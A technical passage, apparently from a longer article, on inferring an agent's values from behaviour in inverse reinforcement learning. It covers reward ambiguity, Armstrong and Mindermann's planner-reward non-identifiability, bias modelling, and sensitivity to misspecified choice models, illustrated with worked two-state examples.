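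The worst-case approach avoids the prior but needs a limit on the rewards. Moving the agent changes its total reward by 1 − c, where c is the potential of state B and can take any value, so without a limit the possible loss is unbounded. Lazzati and Metelli keep all rewards between 0 and 1. In our example, suppose we allow every shaped version of "likes B" whose highest and lowest rewards differ by at most 5. The gain from moving the agent then lies between −3 and 3.67. The best probability of moving it rises from 0.25 to 0.55 with the same data, because the answer depends on the most extreme reward functions we allow.

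Lazzati and Metelli's approach measures how much the ambiguity matters for a particular purpose. In their example, a learner estimates how strongly Alice prefers one way of driving along a road to another. The true value is 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, including a demonstration and several comparisons, the reward functions that fit the feedback give values from −0.62 to 1.02. The midpoint, 0.20, can be wrong by at most 0.82, whereas the value from an arbitrary reward function in the set could be wrong by up to 1.64. But the range includes zero, so the learner still doesn't know which way of driving Alice prefers.

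When the criteria disagree this much, it may be better to keep observing. No choice in the table, random or otherwise, keeps the loss below 0.5 with a probability of at least 0.95. Suppose we could first watch the agent make one choice at γ = 0.9. If it headed for B, we would move it. If it headed for A, the probability of "likes B" would fall to 0.61 and we would leave it alone. The average gain would rise from 0.60 to 0.71, so seeing that choice is worth 0.11 even to an observer who acts on the posterior mean.

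## Can an agent's values be separated from its mistakes?

Extra observations narrow down the reward function only if the observer knows how the demonstrator turns rewards into choices. People often make systematic mistakes that an observer doesn't know about. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and still doesn't finish in time. The student probably underestimated the work. But an observer who attributes the missed deadline to a weakness for short-term pleasures might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

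Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could infer without assuming anything about the agent's mistakes. They treat behaviour as the joint product of a reward function R and a planner p, the whole procedure by which the agent turns a reward function into a policy:

p(R) = π

The observer sees only an agent's policy π and wants to recover the agent's reward function R. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) conclude that behaviour alone reveals nothing about R, and that preferring simple explanations doesn't help.

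### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof is trivial, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always return the same policy.

Suppose the demonstrator in the two-state world always switches in A and stays in B. The table gives five explanations that all predict exactly this behaviour.

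| Pair | Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | Maximises total discounted reward | 1 for each step begun in B |
| Rigid | Follows this policy whatever the reward | 0 everywhere |
| Greedy | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for switching in A or staying in B, otherwise 0 |
| Anti-greedy | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for switching in A or staying in B, otherwise 0 |
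| Sign-flipped | Minimises total discounted reward | −1 for each step begun in B |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the rigid, greedy and anti-greedy pairs degenerate. In the rigid pair, the planner contains the whole policy and the reward function contributes nothing. In the other two, the reward function contains the whole policy and the planner only looks it up. The sign-flipped pair differs because its planner looks ahead as the intended one does, but with the aim of minimising reward.

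Observing an agent in a new environment can expose a shaped reward function, but it does not necessarily help separate the agent's values from its mistakes. We can treat the environment as part of the state, so that one policy describes what the agent does in every environment, and then build the same pairs from that policy.

An observer who wants to help the agent may do badly because of this ambiguity. For any policy, the loss under R and the loss under −R add up to the gap between the best and worst policies under R, so at least one of the two losses is half the gap or more. In the two-state world, an observer who starts in A and heads for B loses nothing if the agent likes B and 1 if it likes A. Staying in A reverses these losses. Tossing a coin to choose between the two plans loses 0.5 on average in either case, and no policy can guarantee a smaller average loss.

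This part was not new. In a review published by NeurIPS, which accepted the paper in 2018, one reviewer pointed out that Tom Everitt and colleagues had proved essentially the same result in 2017 for agents that observe a corrupted reward. The reviewer considered the result about simplicity the main contribution.

### A prior over planners

In Bayesian terms, the observer needs the probability of a policy given a reward function, which is an average over planners:

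P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this likelihood is undefined without P(p), a prior over planners. The choice model ψ(π | R) of Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis has the same role as the left-hand side, so the modeller has to supply the missing assumption by specifying ψ. Their formulation therefore doesn't contradict the theorem.

Under softmax choice, each value of the inverse temperature η defines a planner, so the prior on η is a prior over planners. The Gamma prior on η covers only positive values, and this restriction allows the observer to tell an agent that likes A from one that likes B.

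Suppose an agent likes A and has η = −2, so that it tends to choose the worse action. In A, switching has a Q-value of 1.5 and staying has 2. The odds in favour of switching are exp(−2 × (1.5 − 2)) = e, or about 2.72 to 1. In B, the odds in favour of staying are the same. An agent that likes B and has η = 2 makes the same choices with the same probabilities, and the two agents still match if we change the discount factor or swap the effects of the actions.

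An observer who started with equal probabilities for η = 2 and η = −2, and for the two preferences, would never learn which state the agent likes. If the observer instead gave η = −2 a probability of 1 percent, unlimited data from this agent would raise the probability of "likes B" to at most 99 percent, because only the prior on η separates the two explanations.

*Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) shows how much an observer can learn once the sign is settled. It studies competitive games in which the observer knows neither the players' rewards nor their temperature, the inverse of η. It fixes the scale of the rewards by convention and gives conditions under which the data determine both, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N observations. The observer can then estimate how reliably the players pursue their rewards, assuming that they do pursue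 them.

Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative. Such assumptions concern which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and we cannot learn them by observing behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the problem to David Hume's argument that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is. Ruling out negative values of η is a normative assumption that few people would object to, but saying which particular human choices are mistakes is much harder.

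### Does simplicity favour the right explanation?

Many hypotheses fit any finite set of data, and scientists usually prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure how complex a pair is by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of it. A typical simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit in that program.

They prove that the degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as the simplest pair that fits. We can compute the policy from any pair that fits by running its planner on its reward function. A few more lines of code then turn the policy into a degenerate pair. For the greedy pair, for instance, those lines only have to check whether an action matches the policy and search for the action with the highest reward. If the extra lines take at most c bits, each degenerate pair is at most c bits longer than the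 shortest pair that fits. A pair and its sign-flipped version also differ in length by at most c bits, because putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function turns one into the other.

Both proofs assume a programming language in which c is small. The paper argues that any reasonable language can express these operations briefly, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

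Their conclusion that simplicity leads the observer astray also requires the intended pair to be considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. They conjecture that it is, and support this with informal arguments. One is that the intended pair has to specify the size of every bias in every situation. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner would have to reproduce such details and classify them as mistakes.

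Another argument is that judgements of rationality vary. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. When psychologists asked about the Allais paradox, a problem about choosing between gambles, people disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The paper also notes that philosophers and economists have long tried and failed to find a simple way to infer values from behaviour.

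These arguments show that the intended pair is complex, but not that it is more complex than the shortest program for the policy, which is the comparison that matters. The proofs do not exclude the possibility that this program itself works by running the intended planner on the intended reward function. In that case, the degenerate pairs would have to contain the intended pair and something extra. If each were 20 bits longer, the prior would favour the intended pair over each of them by about a million to one.

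The argument may also prove too much. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, which also allow degenerate pairs, including one whose law just lists everything that happens. If degenerate pairs make simplicity an inadequate guide to choosing explanations in psychology, they would seem to do the same in physics.

One reply is that the intended pair contains information that the policy lacks, because it also determines how far each action falls short of the best one. The intended pair must then be longer than the policy, unless there is a short way to compute these shortfalls from the policy. But this reply assumes what it is meant to show, because if the shortest program for the policy already contains the right planner and reward function, computing the shortfalls adds almost nothing to its length.

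The shortest program that reproduces a person's behaviour is very unlikely to separate their values from their mistakes. It might describe neurons or learned habits, with no component that we would recognise as the person's values. Someone would still have to decide which parts to respect and which to correct. So the conjecture seems likely to be true, although the published arguments for it are weak.

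The sign-flipped pair is a more serious problem because it doesn't depend on the conjecture. Its two extra minus signs don't necessarily make it longer than the intended pair, because length depends on the language used to describe them. A language with a built-in command to maximise makes one version shorter, and a language with a command to minimise may make the other shorter. The comparison with physics also fails here. A physicist can ignore a double negation in a theory because both versions predict the same events, but the two versions here imply opposite actions for an observer who wants to act on the agent's values.

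Other measures of simplicity don't remove the difficulty. Armstrong and Mindermann show that it remains if we also penalise slow programs, at least for the rigid pair, which runs about as fast as the policy itself. Penalising only complex planners favours the greedy pair, and penalising only complex rewards favours the rigid one. If we excluded all three degenerate pairs by name, a pair that is rigid in some states and greedy in others would replace them.

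People's statements about themselves are useful evidence, but they don't avoid the problem either. Someone on the sofa may say that they would be out running if they were more rational. Speech is behaviour, so the rigid planner reproduces this remark along with everything else. To learn from the remark, the observer has to assume that people's statements about their values are usually sincere and at least roughly right.

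### Inferring biases and values together

If normative assumptions are unavoidable, we can state them and see how much they let us infer. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) compute a joint posterior over an agent's utilities, beliefs, noise level and way of discounting the future.

An agent may discount hyperbolically, dividing a reward at delay d by 1 + kd. With k = 1 and delays in days, $100 now beats $110 tomorrow, which is worth $55. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44, compared with $3.23 for $100 in 30 days. The agent therefore plans to wait for the larger sum, but takes the $100 when day 30 arrives. A "naive" agent doesn't foresee this change, while a "sophisticated" one does.

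In the main example, an agent walks through a small town to find lunch. A naive agent that prefers the vegetarian café takes the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and gives in to temptation. A sophisticated agent with the same preference takes a longer route to avoid the shop. Over three trips, the observed agent eats doughnuts twice and reaches the café once, by the longer route. A model without time inconsistency infers that the agent prefers doughnuts and treats the trip to the café as noise. A model that infers preferences and time inconsistency together gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café, because a wish to avoid temptation explains the detour.

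The researchers then asked 50 people, and 27 of them (54 percent) agreed that the agent prefers the café. The paper reports a margin of error of 7 percentage points, but it is about 14, so the survey doesn't show that most people would agree. A test with 120 people who already knew that the agent liked the café gives stronger support. They rated temptation as the most plausible explanation for both kinds of route.

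The noise parameter in Evans and colleagues' model ranges from random choice to perfect maximisation, which excludes the sign-flipped pair. They also treat discounting as a bias and the undiscounted utilities as the agent's real preferences, though the same agent could be described as someone who cares a great deal about immediate pleasure. Because they use human judgement as their standard of correctness, their experiments can test whether the model's normative assumptions match people's, but not whether those assumptions are right.

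An observer who knows an agent's bias can learn more from its mistakes than from rational behaviour. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives an example with two rewards near a dangerous hole. A rational agent moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so its behaviour doesn't reveal which one it prefers. An overoptimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which reveals its preference to an observer who knows that it is overoptimistic.

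### Learning the planner from examples

Evans and colleagues had to list the possible biases in advance. Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data instead, using a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. They assumed an agent plans the same way in similar environments. This alone doesn't exclude the sign-flipped pair, so they tried two further assumptions. In one version, the observer knew the true rewards for some tasks. In the other, the observer assumed the agent was close to optimal and first trained the network to imitate simulated optimal agents.

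They tested both versions on random grids of 196 squares, seven of which had rewards or penalties. The simulated demonstrators were of 12 kinds: optimal, short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident, naive hyperbolic discounting, sophisticated hyperbolic discounting, and a noisy version of each. Each method learned from 8,000 policies. The table shows the reward an agent would obtain by planning optimally for the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum, averaged over all the demonstrators.

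| Method | Reward obtained |
|---|---|
| Assume that the demonstrator is optimal | 67.0% |
| Assume softmax choice | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from 7,000 tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, from a near-optimal start | 86.4% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, without that start | 2.6% |

The last row illustrates the theorem. Without the near-optimal start, the method inferred rewards that were almost useless, but it predicted behaviour best. For an optimal demonstrator, it predicted 72 percent of actions in grids with rearranged walls, compared with 64 percent for the version with the near-optimal start. Choosing a method by its predictive accuracy would therefore have meant choosing the one that learned least about values.

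Learning the planner also made the inferred rewards less accurate, because the network could only approximate good planning. When an exact planner replaced the network, the rewards inferred from an optimal demonstrator yielded 98 percent of the maximum, compared with 87 to 89 percent for the two learning methods. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss of accuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the biases.

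That conclusion is now out of date, at least when some rewards are known. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) skip the planner and train a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour. On the same benchmark, the network came close to the maximum for every kind of demonstrator. They also tested the method on simulated robot arms, where a demonstrator reached towards a goal but never picked up the object it was supposed to move there. A robot trained on the rewards inferred from these gestures alone covered 82 percent of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90 percent when trained on the true rewards. Standard imitation methods made no progress.

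The method could also learn from demonstrators that reliably reached for the wrong place, including the mirror image of the goal. This is possible because we know the agent's rewards in some tasks. If it prefers A to B in one of those tasks but heads for B, we can infer that its η is negative and interpret its other choices accordingly.

Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough network, the inferred rewards approach the posterior mean. The observer doesn't need to specify a choice model, but the new behaviour must come from the same distribution as the training examples. The main robot experiments used 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labelled states each, and the simulator supplied all the labels. To label human behaviour, an experimenter can set a task and assume that the participants want to complete it. This assumption is reasonable for a game, but people's biases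 in a game may differ from their biases in choosing a career, where nobody knows the true reward function.

Looking inside the agent could provide other evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice, who has a strong poker hand, calls a bet by a confident opponent, Bob. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with Bob, want him to win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. These two reward functions are opposites but lead to the same action. If we could read Alice's algorithm, we could check whether she calls when her estimated chance of winning is above one half or below it. But variables in a human brain aren't labelled, so we would first have to establish that the quantity we were reading was her estimate of winning.

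### Mistakes that fade

Some mistakes disappear with experience or attention, which gives the observer another way to recognise them. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer who watches someone still discovering what they like, such as a viewer who tries several genres of film before settling on thrillers.

They first assume only that the viewer has "no regret", meaning that the viewer's average loss per choice, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks towards zero. The observer can then predict the best choice by naming whatever the viewer chose last. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss is at most 1 more than the viewer's. If the viewer's total loss after T choices is at most √T, the observer loses at most 101 over 10,000 choices, or about 0.01 per choice.

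The observer cannot learn much else. Someone who watches only thrillers has no regret whether they hate every other genre or like all genres equally. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can reliably recover the full reward function from such a learner. If the viewer instead makes softmax choices based on estimates that approach the truth, the observer can recover the reward function from how often the viewer chooses each genre. To do this, the observer must know η and fix the sum of the rewards.

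The no-regret assumption excludes the sign-flipped agent, which keeps losing reward forever. But the assumption also implies that every lasting habit is a preference. Evans and colleagues mention people who smoke every day while wishing to quit. Under this assumption, a lifetime of smoking would show that smoking was the best choice by the smoker's own standards.

*Robots That Know What to Ask*, a 2026 paper on robots that learn from demonstrations, deals with mistakes of attention. Suppose a person showing a robot how to carry coffee pays no attention to whether the cup passes over a laptop. They may not mind, or they may not have thought about it. The robot can ask for more demonstrations that focus on this feature. The paper gives the original and additional demonstrations separate rationality parameters, one for each feature, but the same reward function.

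Suppose the person avoids the laptop in 5 of 10 original demonstrations and in 9 of 10 after the question. If we pool them, the person avoids it in 14 of 20, and softmax with η = 1 gives a difference in value of ln(14/6) ≈ 0.85. If the person wasn't paying attention to the laptop in the original demonstrations, only the later ones are informative, and the difference is ln 9 ≈ 2.2. This assumes that the person cared just as much all along. If the question itself made them care, or made them think they were supposed to, the robot will mistake a new preference for an old one.

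### Are there fixed values to find?

All these methods assume that a stable reward function underlies the agent's behaviour, even when the agent makes mistakes. Economists can test this assumption by measuring the same preference in two ways. They can ask people to choose between a safe option and a gamble, and also ask how much each is worth to them. If the answers conflict, people's preferences may be unstable, or their answers may contain random errors.

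*Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) works out which pairs of results stable preferences could produce under various assumptions about noise and differences between people. Even under the strongest assumptions, half of all possible pairs are compatible with stable preferences. In the earlier literature, 45 percent of experiments fall outside this range, compared with 23 percent in a more recent set. Most of the apparent inconsistencies therefore don't show that preferences are unstable. They are not strong evidence of stability either, since so many possible results would have passed the test.

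*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) rejects the assumption altogether. It proposes that people complete patterns learned from their social surroundings, and that preferences result from this process rather than cause it. It treats rational behaviour as another pattern that people can learn. The paper argues that this theory is simpler than rational choice theory, which needs both a mechanism that maximises utility and a utility function for every context.

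This resembles the rigid pair, in which a learned policy accounts for all the behaviour and the reward function is empty. Here, though, it is a serious psychological proposal, defended on grounds of simplicity. The paper cites, as evidence against inverse reinforcement learning, people whose taste changes from rock to electronic music, which no fixed preference between the two can explain. The example is not decisive, because a reward function can depend on what someone has already heard, although each addition of this kind makes the theory harder to test. The argument from simplicity also depends on whether the learned patterns can be described more briefly than the utilities they replace, a comparison that Armstrong and Mindermann could not settle.

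Changing preferences create a practical problem for anyone who acts on inferred values. Suppose an advertisement persuades someone to buy a product they had never wanted. Either they now value it, or the advertisement has impaired their planner without changing their values. Both explanations fit the purchase. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that an observer overrides a person's values when it puts them in a situation where they choose badly by those values. Applying this definition requires already knowing the values. Even an observer who knew them would have a reason to take decisions away from an irrational person, because better decisions would bring more of what the person values. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their framework doesn't yet include a concept of self-determination that would count against doing so.

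## What happens when the assumed link between values and choices is slightly wrong?

Nobody has a perfect model of how people choose, so an observer who infers values always assumes something slightly false. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that for several common kinds of mistake, a small error in the choice model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more favourable conclusion under stronger assumptions. Part of the disagreement is about how to measure the error in an inferred reward.

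### How far apart are two reward functions?

Comparing two reward functions number by number can be misleading. "Likes B" and its shaped version with potentials of 0 and 4 differ by as much as 4, yet they rank all policies the same way. A reward of 0.01 for being in B and a reward of 0.01 for being in A differ by at most 0.01, but they rank policies in opposite orders.

Skalse and Abate's distance removes the differences between reward functions that don't affect the ranking. We first replace each reward function with the version that has the smallest sum of squared rewards, out of all those that potential shaping and next-state redistribution can produce. For "likes B", this version gives −0.3 for staying in A, 0.1 for switching to B, 0.3 for staying in B and −0.1 for leaving B. We then treat these numbers as the coordinates of an arrow and scale it to length 1. The distance between two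 reward functions is half the straight-line distance between the tips of their arrows.

| Reward function | Distance from "likes B" |
|---|---|
| Twice "likes B", or any shaped version of it | 0 |
| Indifferent | 0.5 |
| 1 for each step on which the agent stays where it is | 0.71 |
| Likes A | 1 |

An indifferent agent's reward function has an arrow of zero length, so its distance from every other reward function is 0.5. Skalse and Abate also give 0.5 as the distance between unrelated reward functions, but the arrows of those functions are at right angles, so their tips are √2 apart and the distance is half that, or about 0.71.

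Suppose an observer replaces one policy with another that scores at least as high under the inferred reward. The largest possible loss, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, lies between two fixed multiples of the distance.

### What softmax tolerates

Suppose the observer assumes one choice model and the demonstrator follows another. With unlimited data, the observer learns the demonstrator's policy exactly and picks a reward function that would produce it under the assumed model. Skalse and Abate call the assumed model ε-robust to this misspecification if, for every possible true reward function, every reward function the observer might pick is within a distance ε of the true one. The same limit must hold when the assumed model is correct, and the model must be able to explain every policy the demonstrator might follow.

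A wrong inverse temperature causes no error by this standard. Softmax choice depends only on the product of η and the rewards. An observer who assumes η = 1 when the truth is 2 therefore infers rewards twice as large as the true ones, and the distance between the inferred and true rewards is zero.

Skalse and Abate (2023) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an observer who assumes softmax choice can have the wrong value of η and still rank all policies correctly, but that no other error in the choice model is safe in this way. The true η may depend on the reward function, for example if people choose more carefully when more is at stake, but it must be the same in every state. Suppose an agent likes being in state B, and is careless in state A (η = 1) but careful in B (η = 4). It takes the better action 62 percent of the time in A and 88 percent in B. An observer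 who assumes η = 2 in both states will infer that the agent likes B but also likes staying where it is. The inferred reward is at a distance of 0.37 from the true one.

In this example, the observer still identifies the best policy but misranks worse ones. For an agent that starts in A, the inferred reward ranks never moving above moving at every step, while the true reward ranks them the other way round. Skalse and Abate show in the same paper that softmax identifies the best policies whenever the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often, which is a much weaker requirement than following softmax exactly. A model that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour is not robust to any misspecification, even if the observer only needs to identify the best policies.

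### A slightly wrong discount factor or environment

Skalse and Abate proved in 2024 that if the observer's discount factor or transition function is wrong by any amount, no limit below 0.5 can be guaranteed on the distance between the inferred and true rewards. In 2023 they had presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would lead to nearly correct policies, but the theorems rule out any such guarantee. The theorems cover optimal, softmax and maximum causal entropy behaviour.

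Suppose the demonstrator likes B and has a discount factor of γ = 0.5, but the observer assumes 0.51. The simplest reward that fits is nearly perfect, giving 0.98 for each step in B. But the observer could also choose a reward function that gives −30.6 for moving to B, 30.4 for staying there, 61 for leaving and nothing for staying in A. With γ = 0.51, both reward functions predict the same behaviour. With the demonstrator's real discount factor, the optimal behaviour under the second is to go to A and stay there.

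A wrong transition function has a similar effect. Suppose the switch in A succeeds 90 percent of the time, but the observer thinks it succeeds 89 percent of the time. A reward of −110 for each success and 890 for each failure would average zero if the observer were right, so adding it to any reward function doesn't change the behaviour the observer predicts. But it actually lowers the average reward of each attempt by 10.

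Both examples rely on the ties that also make transfer to new environments unreliable, and both need enormous rewards that nearly cancel. An observer could avoid them by always preferring modest rewards, unless the demonstrator's own reward contains large terms of this kind. Suppose an observer regards someone's impatience as a weakness and wants to help them using a more patient discount factor. Two reward functions can produce identical impatient behaviour but rank policies in opposite orders for a patient agent. Because the behaviour is identical, the observer infers the same thing in both cases. If it infers indifference, it is 0.5 away from the truth in each case, and any other inference is at least 0.71 away in one of them.

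These are worst cases, and Skalse and Abate also discuss a more probabilistic version. Suppose the true reward belongs to a set of plausible reward functions with 95 percent probability, and the observer always picks from that set when it can. If the choice model is ε-robust within the set, the inferred reward is within ε of the true one with at least 95 percent probability. In the two-state world, the set could be rewards that depend only on the state. A wrong discount factor would then change only the scale of the inferred reward.

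### Slightly different behaviour

The demonstrator's policy might also differ slightly from the assumed model's prediction in some unknown way. Skalse and Abate prove that, under any continuous choice model, an arbitrarily small difference can lead the observer to infer a reward that ranks policies in exactly the opposite order to the true reward. A choice model is continuous if small changes in the reward produce only small changes in the policy, as they do under softmax.

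The proof uses agents that are nearly indifferent between A and B. With η = 2, an agent that gets a reward of 0.01 for each step in B goes to B 50.25 percent of the time, and one that gets 0.01 for each step in A goes to B 49.75 percent of the time. Their behaviour differs by only half a percentage point, but the distance between their rewards is 1.

Ignoring reward functions with only small numbers would not solve this, because adding the same potentials of 0 and 4 to both of these rewards makes the numbers large while leaving the preferences just as weak. Any minimum size has to apply to what remains after we remove the shaping. If we knew that the agent took its better action at least 60 percent of the time in each state, an error of half a point could not mislead us about which action was better.

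Mistakes about such weak preferences cause only small losses in absolute terms, so the theorem is less alarming than it sounds. For the agent that gets 0.01 in B, the difference between staying in A forever and staying in B forever is only 0.02. The worse choice counts as a total failure because the distance measures losses relative to the gap between the best and worst policies.

### When small errors stay small

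Hong and colleagues study an observer who picks the reward parameters that make the data most probable. They first show that if actions are continuous, like how hard to press a pedal, a demonstrator can be arbitrarily close to the assumed model in every state and still lead the observer to parameters far from the true ones. The construction is contrived, since the demonstrator has to deviate from the model at exactly the actions that end up in the data.

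Their positive result assumes that the logarithm of each action's probability is strongly concave in the reward parameters. As we move away from the best-fitting parameters in any direction, the fit must then worsen at least as fast as a parabola whose steepness depends on a constant c. Under this assumption, the expected squared error in the parameters is at most

(2/c) × D

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the real and assumed choice probabilities. D is averaged over the states the demonstrator visits. Hong and colleagues also show that D grows at most in proportion to the error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities.

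We can check the bound in the two-state world by letting the reward for being in B, which lies between −1 and 1, be the only unknown. When η is 1, the true reward is 1 and the observer assumes γ = 0.51 instead of 0.5, c is about 0.059, D is about 0.000012, and the bound is 0.0004. The observer infers a reward of 0.98, a squared error of just under 0.0004, so the bound is almost exact here.

Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues measure error by the squared distance between parameters, which can be small even when two rewards rank policies in opposite orders. They also object that the analysis assumes a unique best-fitting reward, which real problems rarely have. Finally, they argue that the strong log-concavity condition is hard to interpret and largely unexamined. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that some simple navigation problems violate this condition.

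The two assumptions explain most of the disagreement. Potential shaping doesn't change the fit, so c would have to be zero in that direction. Hong and colleagues' bound therefore applies only when something has already excluded the equally well-fitting reward functions that Skalse and Abate's theorems on discounting and transitions depend on.

Hong and colleagues' experiments exclude them too, because each has a single unknown number. In three grid worlds, that number was the reward at a goal, and the simulated demonstrators were short-sighted or underestimated how often their moves would go wrong. In a game about landing a spacecraft, it was the position of the landing pad. For one test, ten people played the game, and the researchers trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers blended more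 of this human behaviour into the observer's model, the error in the inferred position fell, with no sudden failures. This is encouraging for problems where we know nearly everything about what a person wants, but it provides little evidence about inferring a whole reward function.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, November 2026) covers richer rewards, which are weighted sums of known features with a limit on the size of the weights. An observer watches an expert under several known transition functions and estimates only the parts of the reward that the demonstrations can reveal, so noise can't push the estimate in directions about which the data contain no information. The main theorems assume that the expert maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, at a known inverse temperature. If the expert falls short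 of this optimum, the guarantees still hold with an additional error proportional to the shortfall. This error is small for a nearly optimal expert, but the guarantee is weak for someone whose biases cause a large shortfall.

### Experiments with the wrong model

*Human irrationality* tested what happens when an observer assumes softmax and the demonstrator has some other bias. The main tests used 20 random environments, each with ten states and two actions. Three states carried rewards, each with four possible values, which gave 64 candidate reward functions, few enough for the researchers to compute the posterior exactly. The simulated people were short-sighted, optimistic, loss-averse or overconfident about controlling chance, among other biases.

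*Human irrationality* scored each posterior by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward. A uniform prior over the 64 candidates scores ln 64 ≈ 4.16. The paper found that wrongly assuming softmax could lead to a worse score than this, which means the observer gave the true reward less probability after watching the person than before. In one grid world, for example, a short-sighted person went to a nearby reward because they could not see far enough ahead to consider a larger one. The softmax observer took this as evidence that the nearby reward was worth almost as much as the larger one.

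An observer with an approximately right model often did much better than one who assumed softmax. This was true of an observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength, and of one who mistook a person who plans only a few steps ahead for one who discounts the future heavily. These results are consistent with the theorem about discount factors. The theorem relies on huge rewards that nearly cancel, and the set of only 64 candidates didn't include any.

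An observer can also be wrong about which options a person considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper, larger pack beside it. An observer who thinks the shopper saw both will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging and paying more.

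Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors on four grids of 400 squares, some of which contained lava. The person chose the best route from one list, and the observer interpreted the choice as if it came from another. The table shows the average reward lost over 24 trials of each kind, compared with an observer who had the right list. A negative number means the wrong list helped.

| Could the person choose the best route on either list? | Observer's list | Average loss |
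|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves out some of the person's options | 0.04 |
| Yes | Adds options the person lacked | −0.04 |
| Yes | Does both | −0.001 |
| No | Adds options the person lacked | 0.23 |
| No | Does both | 2.06 |

Adding options to the observer's list is harmless if the person would have rejected them anyway, because the extra comparisons are then correct. The worst errors occurred when the person lacked the best route and the observer also overlooked routes the person had rejected. The largest loss in these cases was 24.7. In one of them, the person picked the better of two poor routes. Every alternative on the observer's list was shorter and crossed less lava, so the observer concluded that the person liked long walks through lava.

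Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest erring towards a long list. They also report that observers tended to be overconfident when their list was too short and underconfident when it was too long. One would expect the reverse, because someone with only one option reveals nothing by taking it, so the paper may contain a sign error.

The median loss was zero for every kind of error, so most mistaken lists didn't change what the observer did. But the researchers generated the lists at random, and real oversights follow patterns. In a separate test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, although avoiding the lava altogether would have been better. This natural-looking bias led to a loss of 0.67.

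### Confidence in the wrong reward

A posterior measures uncertainty about the reward assuming the choice model is right. More data reduce that uncertainty even if the model is wrong.

Suppose an agent in the two-state world gets 1 for each step begun in B and pays 0.5 each time it switches. It is impatient, with γ = 0.2, and chooses by softmax with η = 2. The discounted benefit of moving from A to B is less than the cost, so the agent switches only 38 percent of the time. Once in B, it stays 82 percent of the time. The observer knows η and the cost of switching but assumes γ = 0.5, and considers two equally likely hypotheses: the agent likes B as much as it really does, or it doesn't care where it is.

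An agent that liked B and had γ = 0.5 would usually leave A, so the observer takes the demonstrator's reluctance to leave as a sign that it doesn't care about B. The odds in favour of this false hypothesis are typically about 300 to 1 after 100 choices and about 90,000 to 1 after 200. If the observer could move the demonstrator to B without penalty, it would see no reason to, although the move would raise the demonstrator's total reward by 1.25.

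The observer could have noticed that something was wrong. An agent that doesn't care where it is would switch in A 27 percent of the time and stay in B 73 percent of the time. After a few hundred choices, the demonstrator's 38 and 82 percent would be hard to attribute to chance. The posterior doesn't show this mismatch because it only compares the hypotheses with each other, so an observer should also check whether the favoured hypothesis predicts the data well.

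This check fails if the observer allows every possible reward function. A softmax model can then fit any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, whatever discount factor and transition function the observer assumes, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the assumptions are right.

### Would more priors help?

A Bayesian can reply that the observer in the example should have been uncertain about the discount factor. The prior on η matters least here of those that Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis suggest, because a wrong η does not change the ranking of policies.

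In the example, putting a prior on the discount factor usually lets the observer infer the agent's values correctly. If the observer starts out considering γ = 0.2 and γ = 0.5 equally likely, then after 200 choices the odds are typically about 100 to 1 in favour of the true hypothesis (the agent likes B and is impatient) over the hypothesis that it doesn't care.

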